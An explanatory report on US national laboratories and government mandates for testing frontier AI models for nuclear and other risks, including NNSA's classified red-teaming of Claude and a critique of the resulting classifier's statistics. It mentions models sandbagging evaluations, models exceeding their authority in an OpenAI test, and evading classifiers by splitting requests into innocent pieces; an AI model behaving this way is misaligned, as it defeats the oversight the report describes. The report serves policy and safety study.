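# Government national laboratories in AI safety and interpretability research

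## What national laboratories are and what AI safety research needs

National laboratories are large research institutions that governments own or fund to do long-term work in the public interest. In the United States, the name usually means the 17 laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE). The government set up the oldest, such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, during the Second World War to develop the atomic bomb. Several of the 17 now also do AI safety research, which is research into what harm AI systems could do and how to prevent it. They test whether advanced models could help someone build a weapon, provide computing power to other researchers, and study how models work inside.

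Private companies build AI models and do a great deal of safety research. What a government laboratory can add depends on its legal form, the secrets it is allowed to hold, and what the research requires.

### Ownership and contracts

The federal government runs most of its laboratories with its own employees, but contractors operate every DOE laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to an overview by Jefferson Lab, one of the 17. The contractor can be a university, a group of universities, a non-profit or a company. For instance, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, and Stanford runs SLAC, a laboratory built around a particle accelerator.

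The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, whose managers wanted the best scientists and engineers they could recruit. Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* page, the government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. The contractors' average fee is below 3.5% of a laboratory's annual operating costs, according to DOE's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page.

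In law, the 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. An FFRDC works for the US government under a long-term contract that restricts its outside work. An agency may create one only for a lasting research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 of them for the Congressional Research Service. DOE sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. The 41 include 10 centers for policy study and analysis, several of which the RAND Corporation runs, and 5 centers that do systems engineering, so not all FFRDCs are laboratories in the everyday sense.

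An FFRDC may see government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor may not, including companies' proprietary information. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest, disclose its activities to its sponsor, and not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The ban on competing does not extend to its parent organisation. These terms make it less risky for an AI company to lend an unreleased model to an FFRDC than to another firm.

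Contracts last up to five years, and the agency can renew them after a review for up to five years at a time. They can last for decades; Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. DOE can also replace the contractor and keep the laboratory. It did so at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems, though Gallo notes that the University of California belonged to both the outgoing and incoming teams.

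Both the stability and the freedom have limits. A long contract does not guarantee each year's funding. Dabbs and Marshall (2025), in *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs*, reported that the administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would cut major laboratory programmes sharply even as it favoured AI. Contractors avoid many federal restrictions on pay and hiring, which is much of the reason for the model, but some critics think DOE has reduced this benefit. In 2013, three think tanks with quite different politics jointly complained that DOE officials were pre-approving decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers.

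The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also a federal laboratory, but it belongs to the Commerce Department and is run by government employees. It is not an FFRDC, though it sponsors a small one for cybersecurity. The Commerce Department's AI testing body began at NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. Since 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because US agencies replaced the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" that year. Choosing whether DOE or Commerce should test models therefore means choosing between two kinds of public laboratory.

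### Science laboratories and weapons laboratories

DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge. These ten host large scientific installations that outside researchers can use, which the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* overview calls user facilities.

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories. They answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has been part of DOE since 2000 but has some independence from the rest of the department. *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin, 2024) lists NNSA's duties as maintaining the US nuclear stockpile, providing nuclear fuel to the Navy, responding to nuclear and radiological emergencies, and working against the spread of nuclear weapons.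 Other parts of DOE oversee the remaining four laboratories.

In fiscal 2025, the three weapons laboratories spent more federal research money than the ten Office of Science laboratories combined, and about a third of the total for all federally funded research and development centers. Sandia spent $4.6 billion, Los Alamos $4.0 billion and Livermore $2.1 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. The division between science and security laboratories is not strict, though. Pacific Northwest, an Office of Science laboratory, spent $233 million from the Defense Department in the same year.

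### Classification and Restricted Data

Most American secrets become secret because an official decides, under a presidential order, that a piece of information needs protection, and marks it. Nuclear secrets follow a different law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a category called Restricted Data, which takes in all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
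- the use of that material to produce energy

Restricted Data excludes data that DOE has declassified or moved to another category. The Atomic Energy Act gives DOE authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Federal Register, 2018).

Unlike other categories, this one depends on the subject of the information, regardless of who produced it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until the department's classification director decides. The rules apply to any "person" who generates such information, including a corporation. As a safeguard for private work, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify information generated without a government contract, and they must do so in writing and publish a notice. A leak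 does not automatically declassify information.

So a language model could apparently produce Restricted Data by working out a correct detail of weapon design, even if nobody at the company had ever seen classified information.

The same law makes it hard for a company to test whether its model can explain a difficult step in building a bomb. To write a question with an answer key, the company needs the right answer, which may be Restricted Data. It could instead ask someone to grade the model's reply, but a grader without a security clearance cannot tell a correct reply from a plausible mistake, and a grader with one is not allowed to pass the answer on. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in published literature, since a confirmation can do more damage than the original text. That rule is about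 publications, but marking a model's answer correct would reveal the same information. The test therefore has to happen somewhere that can keep both the questions and the grades secret, and the company learns only what the government chooses to release.

Companies can still run some tests of a model's nuclear knowledge. For OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (February 2025), which covers a web-browsing research tool, a nuclear security fellow at MIT wrote 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones that required expert knowledge. The tool answered 74% of the harder set correctly. OpenAI concluded that the tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It also said that its assessment was limited because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require DOE's involvement.

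Anthropic has likewise described nuclear risk as hard for a private company to evaluate alone. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, claimed in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation." Although it comes from an agency official, the claim is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons because the law makes knowledge about them secret from the start. The claim does not apply to other dangers. No statute makes knowledge of biology secret in this way, and OpenAI designed its long-form questions on biological threats with a private firm, Gryphon Scientific.

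### Testing models, studying them and using them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden results. NNSA staff tested Anthropic's Claude models this way for a year in a secure environment, looking for nuclear risks.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other available help, such as a web search. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 20 of 100 similar novices complete it with only the web, the uplift is ten percentage points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists uplift studies among its priorities for biological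 and chemical security.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model processes text about explosives, suppress the pattern, and see whether the model's answers change.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. For *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they exceeded their authority. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

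Testing a model for danger and studying how it works are different jobs. A red team can show that a model gives out dangerous instructions without knowing why, and an interpretability researcher can explain part of a model's computation that poses no danger. Casper and Mindermann call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful abilities, which is known as sandbagging. If models do this, their answers alone are poor evidence of what they can do, and evaluators have more reason to use interpretability to examine the computation behind those answers.

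Using AI to do science differs from safety research because the model is a tool, not the thing under study. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a classified supercomputer, to speed up its national security research, as the Department of Energy (DOE) describes in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*. Although this is sensitive work at a weapons laboratory, it is not a safety test. The Genesis Mission, DOE's programme for accelerating research with AI, also focuses mainly on science.

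The activities are easy to confuse because the same organisations do both. When Anthropic announced its part in the Genesis Mission, it described helping DOE's scientists and also the system for detecting nuclear misuse that it had built with NNSA. A laboratory's total number of AI projects, or its total AI budget, is therefore a poor measure of its safety research because it combines the two.

### What the research needs

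Safety research on frontier models needs computing power, specialist knowledge, trained people and access to the models. A national laboratory inherently has some of these and has to ask other organizations for the rest.

Specialist knowledge is the clearest example of what national laboratories can offer AI safety research. The weapons laboratories know things about nuclear weapons that no AI company may lawfully know, and they have cleared staff and secure rooms for working with that knowledge. Laboratories also have supercomputers, which they use to simulate weapons, reactors and materials. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes those simulations as running at scales unmatched elsewhere. But DOE bought the supercomputers for that work, and AI safety research has to compete with it for time on them.

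The laboratories have some of the staff that AI safety research needs. They employ physicists, chemists, biologists and engineers, and long contracts help to retain them. But people who can judge a bomb design usually can't analyze the inner workings of a language model, and AI companies also want to hire those who can.

National laboratories lack access to frontier AI models. CSIS contrasts frontier AI, which private firms have driven, with nuclear weapons, space exploration and the internet, which developed largely under the Defense Department. These firms decide who can use their models and in what form. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. A tester who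 has only the public form measures the model and its safeguards together, and cannot easily tell how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. Interpretability research usually also requires access to the model's learned parameters.

Laboratories can get around this by studying open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect without permission. However, Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

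### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well the laboratories use what they have is uneven. Laws, orders and agreements establish who is responsible for testing models, but they do not show that the testing has been done. Only classified testing by weapons experts can check a model's answers against real nuclear secrets, but the public sees little of it beyond the conclusions. Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift, provided that the participants and tasks resemble the ones people worry about.

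Automated tests and simulated systems are cheaper, and researchers can run the same test on many models, though a model that scores well on a set of questions may not be able to cause harm. Interpretability experiments can identify what inside a model produces a behaviour, but the finding may not hold for a larger or newer model. Records of machines, staff and money show how much a laboratory could do, and programmes in other countries help to show which features of the American system are necessary and which are accidents of its history.

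## Official mandates and agreements: who is assigned to test AI models

Congress has not required anyone to test frontier models before companies release them. Presidents and agencies have instead assigned the work through executive orders, memoranda and agreements with companies. A presidential order binds federal agencies, but a later order can cancel it. An agreement between two departments may not bind either of them, and companies sign testing agreements by choice.

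None of these documents proves that a test took place. An agency can miss its deadline, run out of money or do the work in secret without any change to the published text. The published testing provisions don't name individual laboratories. They assign tasks to DOE or NNSA, which then direct laboratory staff to take part.

### The agreement between DOE and Commerce

The earliest of these assignments is the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department, which officials signed between July 22 and August 22, 2024. Under it, DOE leads all classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats. Commerce leads unclassified tests for other threats, including hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and models that act autonomously or escape human control. DOE also tests for chemical and biological threats, so its work overlaps with Commerce's.

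Commerce takes the lead in negotiating with AI companies for access to models, both for its own tests and for DOE's. This matters because the laboratories lack access more than anything else. The agreement still lets each department work separately with private organisations, as NNSA has done with Anthropic.

DOE agreed to tell Commerce about suitable testbeds, which are controlled copies or simulations of real systems for trying AI models safely. It also promised its "best effort within existing processes" when Commerce asks for supercomputer time. Commerce staff can learn classified results only if they have security clearances and a need to know.

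The agreement creates no legal obligations and transfers no money. It runs for five years, until August 2029, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. Its background section cites tasks from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump cancelled in January 2025. But the two departments signed under their own statutes, so the cancellation did not end the agreement, which is still in force unless one of them has withdrawn.

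### The nuclear testing duty and its repeal

In October 2024, Biden wrote much of this division of labour into a presidential directive, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). It put the AI Safety Institute at NIST in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of AI models before release, except for nuclear risk, which it left to DOE. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying, 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could help with hacking.

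DOE also had 120 days. Working mainly through NNSA, it had to "seek to develop the capability" to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden specified what this should include:

- facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data
- automated tests, with regular updates
- an interface through which human experts could red-team models
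- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely, including open-weight models and companies' proprietary ones

DOE had to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 180 days, and within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model. Testers had to evaluate the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can improve performance on a particular task. Testing both versions helps show what the model does as delivered and what a determined user could get it to do.

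DOE had to send the President an assessment within 270 days and every year after that. In it, DOE had to summarise the findings on each model, recommend any corrective action, including steps to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data, and judge whether the testing methods were adequate.

The duties on chemical and biological weapons were looser. DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to plan future classified tests, and DOE had 270 days to start a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run them. The planners also had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. Biden also told eight agencies, including DOE, to prioritise research on AI safety, and listed interpretability as a possible subject.

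Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, said in the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* that the government had a responsibility to evaluate AI's potential impacts. Outside experts mostly welcomed the classified tests. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers argued that unclassified assessments had obvious limits for risks such as nuclear proliferation. A colleague, Vivek Chilukuri, pointed out that any deadline after January 20, 2025, would depend on the next administration. All of DOE's testing deadlines fell after that date.

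DOE's assessments under NSM-25 were for the President, not the public, so the memorandum gave outsiders no way to check whether the department met its deadlines. Trump left NSM-25 in place for more than 16 months after taking office, then repealed it on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers, but gave no reason specific to testing AI models for nuclear risks.

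NSPM-11 mainly promotes the use of AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gives the Secretary of Energy several tasks, but the published text contains no order to test frontier models for nuclear or radiological risk. The closest task is to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, a duty the Secretary shares with the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA. These partnerships "may" include joint red-team exercises, but their purpose is to secure American models, not to test whether a model could help someone build a bomb. The threats they are meant to address include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers.

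DOE must also, in effect, be consulted on a plan for computing facilities, which should include an AI test range for national security uses if Congress funds it. DOE must use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security missions.

NSPM-11 leaves agencies' statutory authority intact, including DOE's authority over Restricted Data. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so a duty to test AI models for nuclear risks may exist in secret. The only public arrangement left is DOE's 2024 agreement with Commerce, which is not binding. The repeal also ended NSM-25's requirement that every agency testing AI models for safety share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The agreement provides only for DOE to share outcomes "as appropriate".

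### TRAINS and the Commerce Department's testing body

The AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024. The institute chaired the taskforce, which was set up partly to carry out NSM-25. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were DOE and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members would develop new tests and jointly conduct risk assessments and red-teaming exercises on subjects from nuclear security to critical infrastructure.

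By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. Trump repealed NSM-25 a month later, but this did not necessarily end the taskforce, because Commerce had set it up itself. The membership figures show that most of DOE's laboratories could take part in joint testing from the start, but they do not include how many models any laboratory examined.

The institute that chairs TRAINS has changed its name twice. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 (House Science Committee, 2026), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI in 2026. It remains the companies' main government contact for testing, and its agreements with them are still voluntary.

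The center's stated concerns have changed since 2024, when Commerce's list of threats included autonomy and loss of control. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page now describes a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." These are examples, so the focus may include other risks. The center also compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and represents US interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. It coordinates with DOE on developing and running tests, but its list does not mention nuclear weapons.

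The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) reinforced the center's role. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as new kinds of cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction. The plan also recommended evaluation guidelines for agencies and meetings twice a year to discuss evaluations. It gave DOE a part in gathering intelligence on foreign frontier projects and separately backed interpretability research.

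In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put government testing first among the plan's promising proposals, but wrote that the plan's value would depend on later orders and agency action. The plan makes recommendations and does not itself create duties. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations, which is a weaker standard than completion.

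On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it had renegotiated from earlier partnerships to reflect the plan and Lutnick's directions. The center reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

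The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through TRAINS. This gives the laboratories a way to reach unreleased models through Commerce, but it does not guarantee them access or assign them to test. The 40 evaluations are better evidence of activity than a mandate is, but CAISI did not say how many involved a national laboratory.

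Anthropic and OpenAI signed earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### The Genesis Mission

DOE's largest AI assignment is the Genesis Mission, which concerns science. Trump launched it on November 24, 2025 with Executive Order 14363, which remains in force. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for combining the laboratories' supercomputers, government data and AI models into one platform. Researchers are to use the platform to test hypotheses, automate their work and make discoveries faster.

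The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges for the mission in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. DOE must report every year on matters such as scientific advances, publications, partnerships and the number of people using the platform. The order requires security checks on users and the systems they work with. It does not require anyone to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, or require DOE to report on such tests.

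The mission could still help safety research indirectly. DOE must draw up standard terms for sharing data and models with outside partners, and a laboratory that already has a contract with an AI company may find it easier to arrange a safety test. But an agreement to use a model in physics research does not entitle the laboratory to a version without safeguards. The order also gives the laboratories a reason to put science ahead of safety tests when they allocate computing time, because DOE must report on the science but not on the tests.

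### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, three days before repealing NSM-25, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new process for examining frontier models. It is about hacking. The process, as set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring and comparing models.
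2. The NSA's director decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House officials, CISA and others in the Defense Department.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

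The period of up to 30 days comes before release to trusted partners, which may come before public release. Developers can decline to take part. The order prohibits using this process to require a licence or any other permission to release a model.

DOE has no named role in this. CAISI doesn't either, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. They may work with "other agencies, as appropriate", which would allow but not require them to involve DOE and its laboratories. Because the benchmarks measure hacking, a model that was mediocre at hacking but knew a lot about nuclear weapons could fall below the threshold.

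The Congressional Research Service also said the process could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short. The order relies on existing budgets. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned whether CISA could do its part of the work, since the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

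The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration has gone beyond the voluntary process by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A company deciding whether to volunteer its model would presumably take that into account.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1, 2026 to design the voluntary framework, which contains the detailed rules for companies. A White House official told Axios that the agencies met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

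On August 4, officials went over the finished framework with companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). According to The Next Web, the executive order makes the benchmarks classified, but the framework itself is not classified. The White House therefore chose to keep it private. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

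What the public knows of the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They described the rules in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition.
- It excludes open models.
- During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did.
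- Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

If this account is right, "national security risks" may cover more than the hacking ability that the order tells the agencies to measure. That broader scope, or the involvement of several agencies, could give DOE's nuclear experts a role, but neither assigns them one. The laboratories can still access open models, which the framework leaves out, but nobody has a duty under the framework to examine them.

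Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies over the secrecy around the AI testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Also in September, people familiar with the process told Axios that it was still unclear how companies should approach the government, who would review the models and which models counted. The framework is therefore evidence to outsiders of little more than a process on paper.

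### Limits on what the center can publish

Reports in June 2026 that the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its findings trace back to one Wall Street Journal article, by Amrith Ramkumar on June 9. Senator Ted Budd cited the article in a June 26 letter asking two White House officials to let the center publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The letter is evidence that Budd took the report seriously, but it does not independently confirm it.

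According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center would probably keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some officials thought Executive Order 14409 assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

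The restriction was apparently not total, or did not last. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the article. But a report on a Chinese model is easier to publish than one on an unreleased American model, because it involves no American company's secrets. It is therefore still unclear whether the center may publish its findings about American models.

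### Who does what in late 2026

The published documents now divide the work as follows. The entries for DOE come from its 2024 agreement with Commerce because Trump has repealed the directive that required testing AI models for nuclear risks.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CAISSI leads | NSA leads, with the Treasury Department and CISA helping to develop the benchmarks |
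| Nuclear and radiological weapons | DOE leads | DOE leads, with NNSA's expertise |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISSI leads; DOE also tests | DOE tests; no published order now sets a deadline or programme |

The law on Restricted Data gives NNSA more control in practice over testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks than its mandate alone would. DOE has no comparable control over testing for chemical and biological risks.

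The arrangement may not last. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Government Executive, *White House*). Its findings could lead Trump to divide the work differently.

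## Classified expert testing: nuclear weapons knowledge

NNSA began testing Anthropic's commercial AI model, Claude, for nuclear risks in April 2024, six months before Biden required such testing in NSM-25. The work led to a safety classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic built it with NNSA's advice but did not receive the classified information behind that advice. This is probably the best-documented case of classified AI testing in the United States, but nearly all the public information comes from Anthropic, and it covers the classifier far better than what NNSA learned about the models.

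### Red teaming in a Top Secret environment

NNSA's experts first tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find out whether someone could misuse the models to develop a weapon. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through Amazon Web Services. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The pilot programme was due to end in February 2025, but Anthropic was still working with NNSA on evaluations that August.

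An expert's question about a weapon can reveal as much as an answer, so testers on an ordinary commercial system would have to stay vague. In a classified setting, they can ask about a specific secret, recognise a correct detail in the reply and follow it up.

A positive finding is very strong evidence, because a model that correctly explains a classified step has shown the testers that it can, without any need for statistics. A negative finding is weaker, because the model may have refused to answer or the testers may not have asked the right question. To judge a negative finding, an outsider would want to know how long the experts tried, whether they had a version of Claude without safeguards, and how its answers compared with what the same experts could find in a library. Anthropic's public accounts include none of these details. The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings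 with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but it did not disclose the findings to the public.

The existence of the classifier does not show whether NNSA found real problems in Claude. NNSA may have found none and wanted a precaution against later models.

### From secrets to a shareable list

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, after a year of red teaming. It described the process roughly as follows:

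1. NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of risk indicators. These help to tell a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.
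4. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones from them, and ran these through the classifier.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

This can work because the classifier only has to recognise a kind of conversation. It does not have to judge whether an answer about weapons is correct, which would require information that the law keeps secret.

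Each indicator reveals something about what weapons experts consider important, so NNSA had to decide which ones were safe to share. Anthropic could not build any indicators NNSA withheld into the classifier. Only someone with access to both the list and the classified information could tell how much NNSA left out.

Artificial prompts also let NNSA and Anthropic work together even though NNSA could not share its classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic said that reconciling the constraints of a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

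### The classifier's test results

Anthropic used more than 300 artificial prompts to validate the system, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, which Anthropic advertised as 96% accuracy.

The other 5.2% of harmful prompts passed as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described these errors as harmless conversations that the tool labelled harmful, but Axios later corrected this. A missed conversation could help someone build a weapon, while a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time or annoys a student.

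Anthropic's announcement did not give the number of harmless prompts, but the published percentages allow an estimate. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all the prompts. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful and 27% harmless. For example, a set of 316 prompts would reproduce all the published figures if 231 were harmful, the classifier missed 12 of those, and 85 were harmless. The claim of zero false alarms is therefore probably based on fewer than 100 harmless prompts.

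A classifier can make no errors on a small sample and still have a true error rate above zero. Suppose, generously, that 150 of the prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts would still label all 150 correctly about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰), so by the usual 95% standard, a perfect score is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. With 85 harmless prompts, that limit rises to about 3.5%, and a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would get a perfect score 43% of the time.

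Even these limits assume that the test prompts were a fair sample of real harmless conversations, which they were not. Anthropic described them as clear examples, and real conversations turned out to be messier. Anthropic also refined the classifier after each round of feedback, and did not say in its announcement whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused prompts that had guided the changes, the figures would overstate how well the classifier performs on unfamiliar ones.

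The test is also somewhat circular, because Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators and generated the test prompts from NNSA's examples. A high score therefore shows that the classifier had learned what NNSA considers a worrying conversation. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier would catch someone who breaks a request into innocent-looking pieces or takes an approach that NNSA did not list.

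### Why most alarms could be false

Conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, many of the flagged conversations can be harmless. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that such conversations are rare but did not give a number, so the following example uses an invented one.

Suppose 100 out of every million conversations are concerning. At the published detection rate, the classifier catches about 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real, even though the classifier labels about 99% of conversations correctly.

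The share of real alarms depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 35,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

All four false-alarm rates are compatible with a perfect score on 85 harmless prompts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would need a perfect score on about 30,000 harmless prompts. A larger share of alarms would also be real if concerning conversations were much more common than in the example. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, half the alarms would be real if these conversations made up about 1% of all traffic.

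The classifier is still useful because it would cut a million conversations to about 10,000 while keeping most of the dangerous ones. A second check could then examine those 10,000 more closely. But a company should not block or report users based on this classifier's flag alone.

### Performance on real conversations

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

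Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. In the example above, if this step cleared 99% of the 10,000 false alarms and kept all the real ones, 100 false alarms would remain, and about half of the remaining alarms would be real. The announcement gave no error rate for the second step, which could also clear a conversation that should stay flagged.

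The best evidence that the classifier works outside the laboratory is that it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who happened to be running routine tests and did not know about the classifier. This is more convincing than a test that Anthropic arranged for the purpose. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts the red teamers sent, and prompts from professional testers may be easier to detect than those of someone trying to avoid attention.

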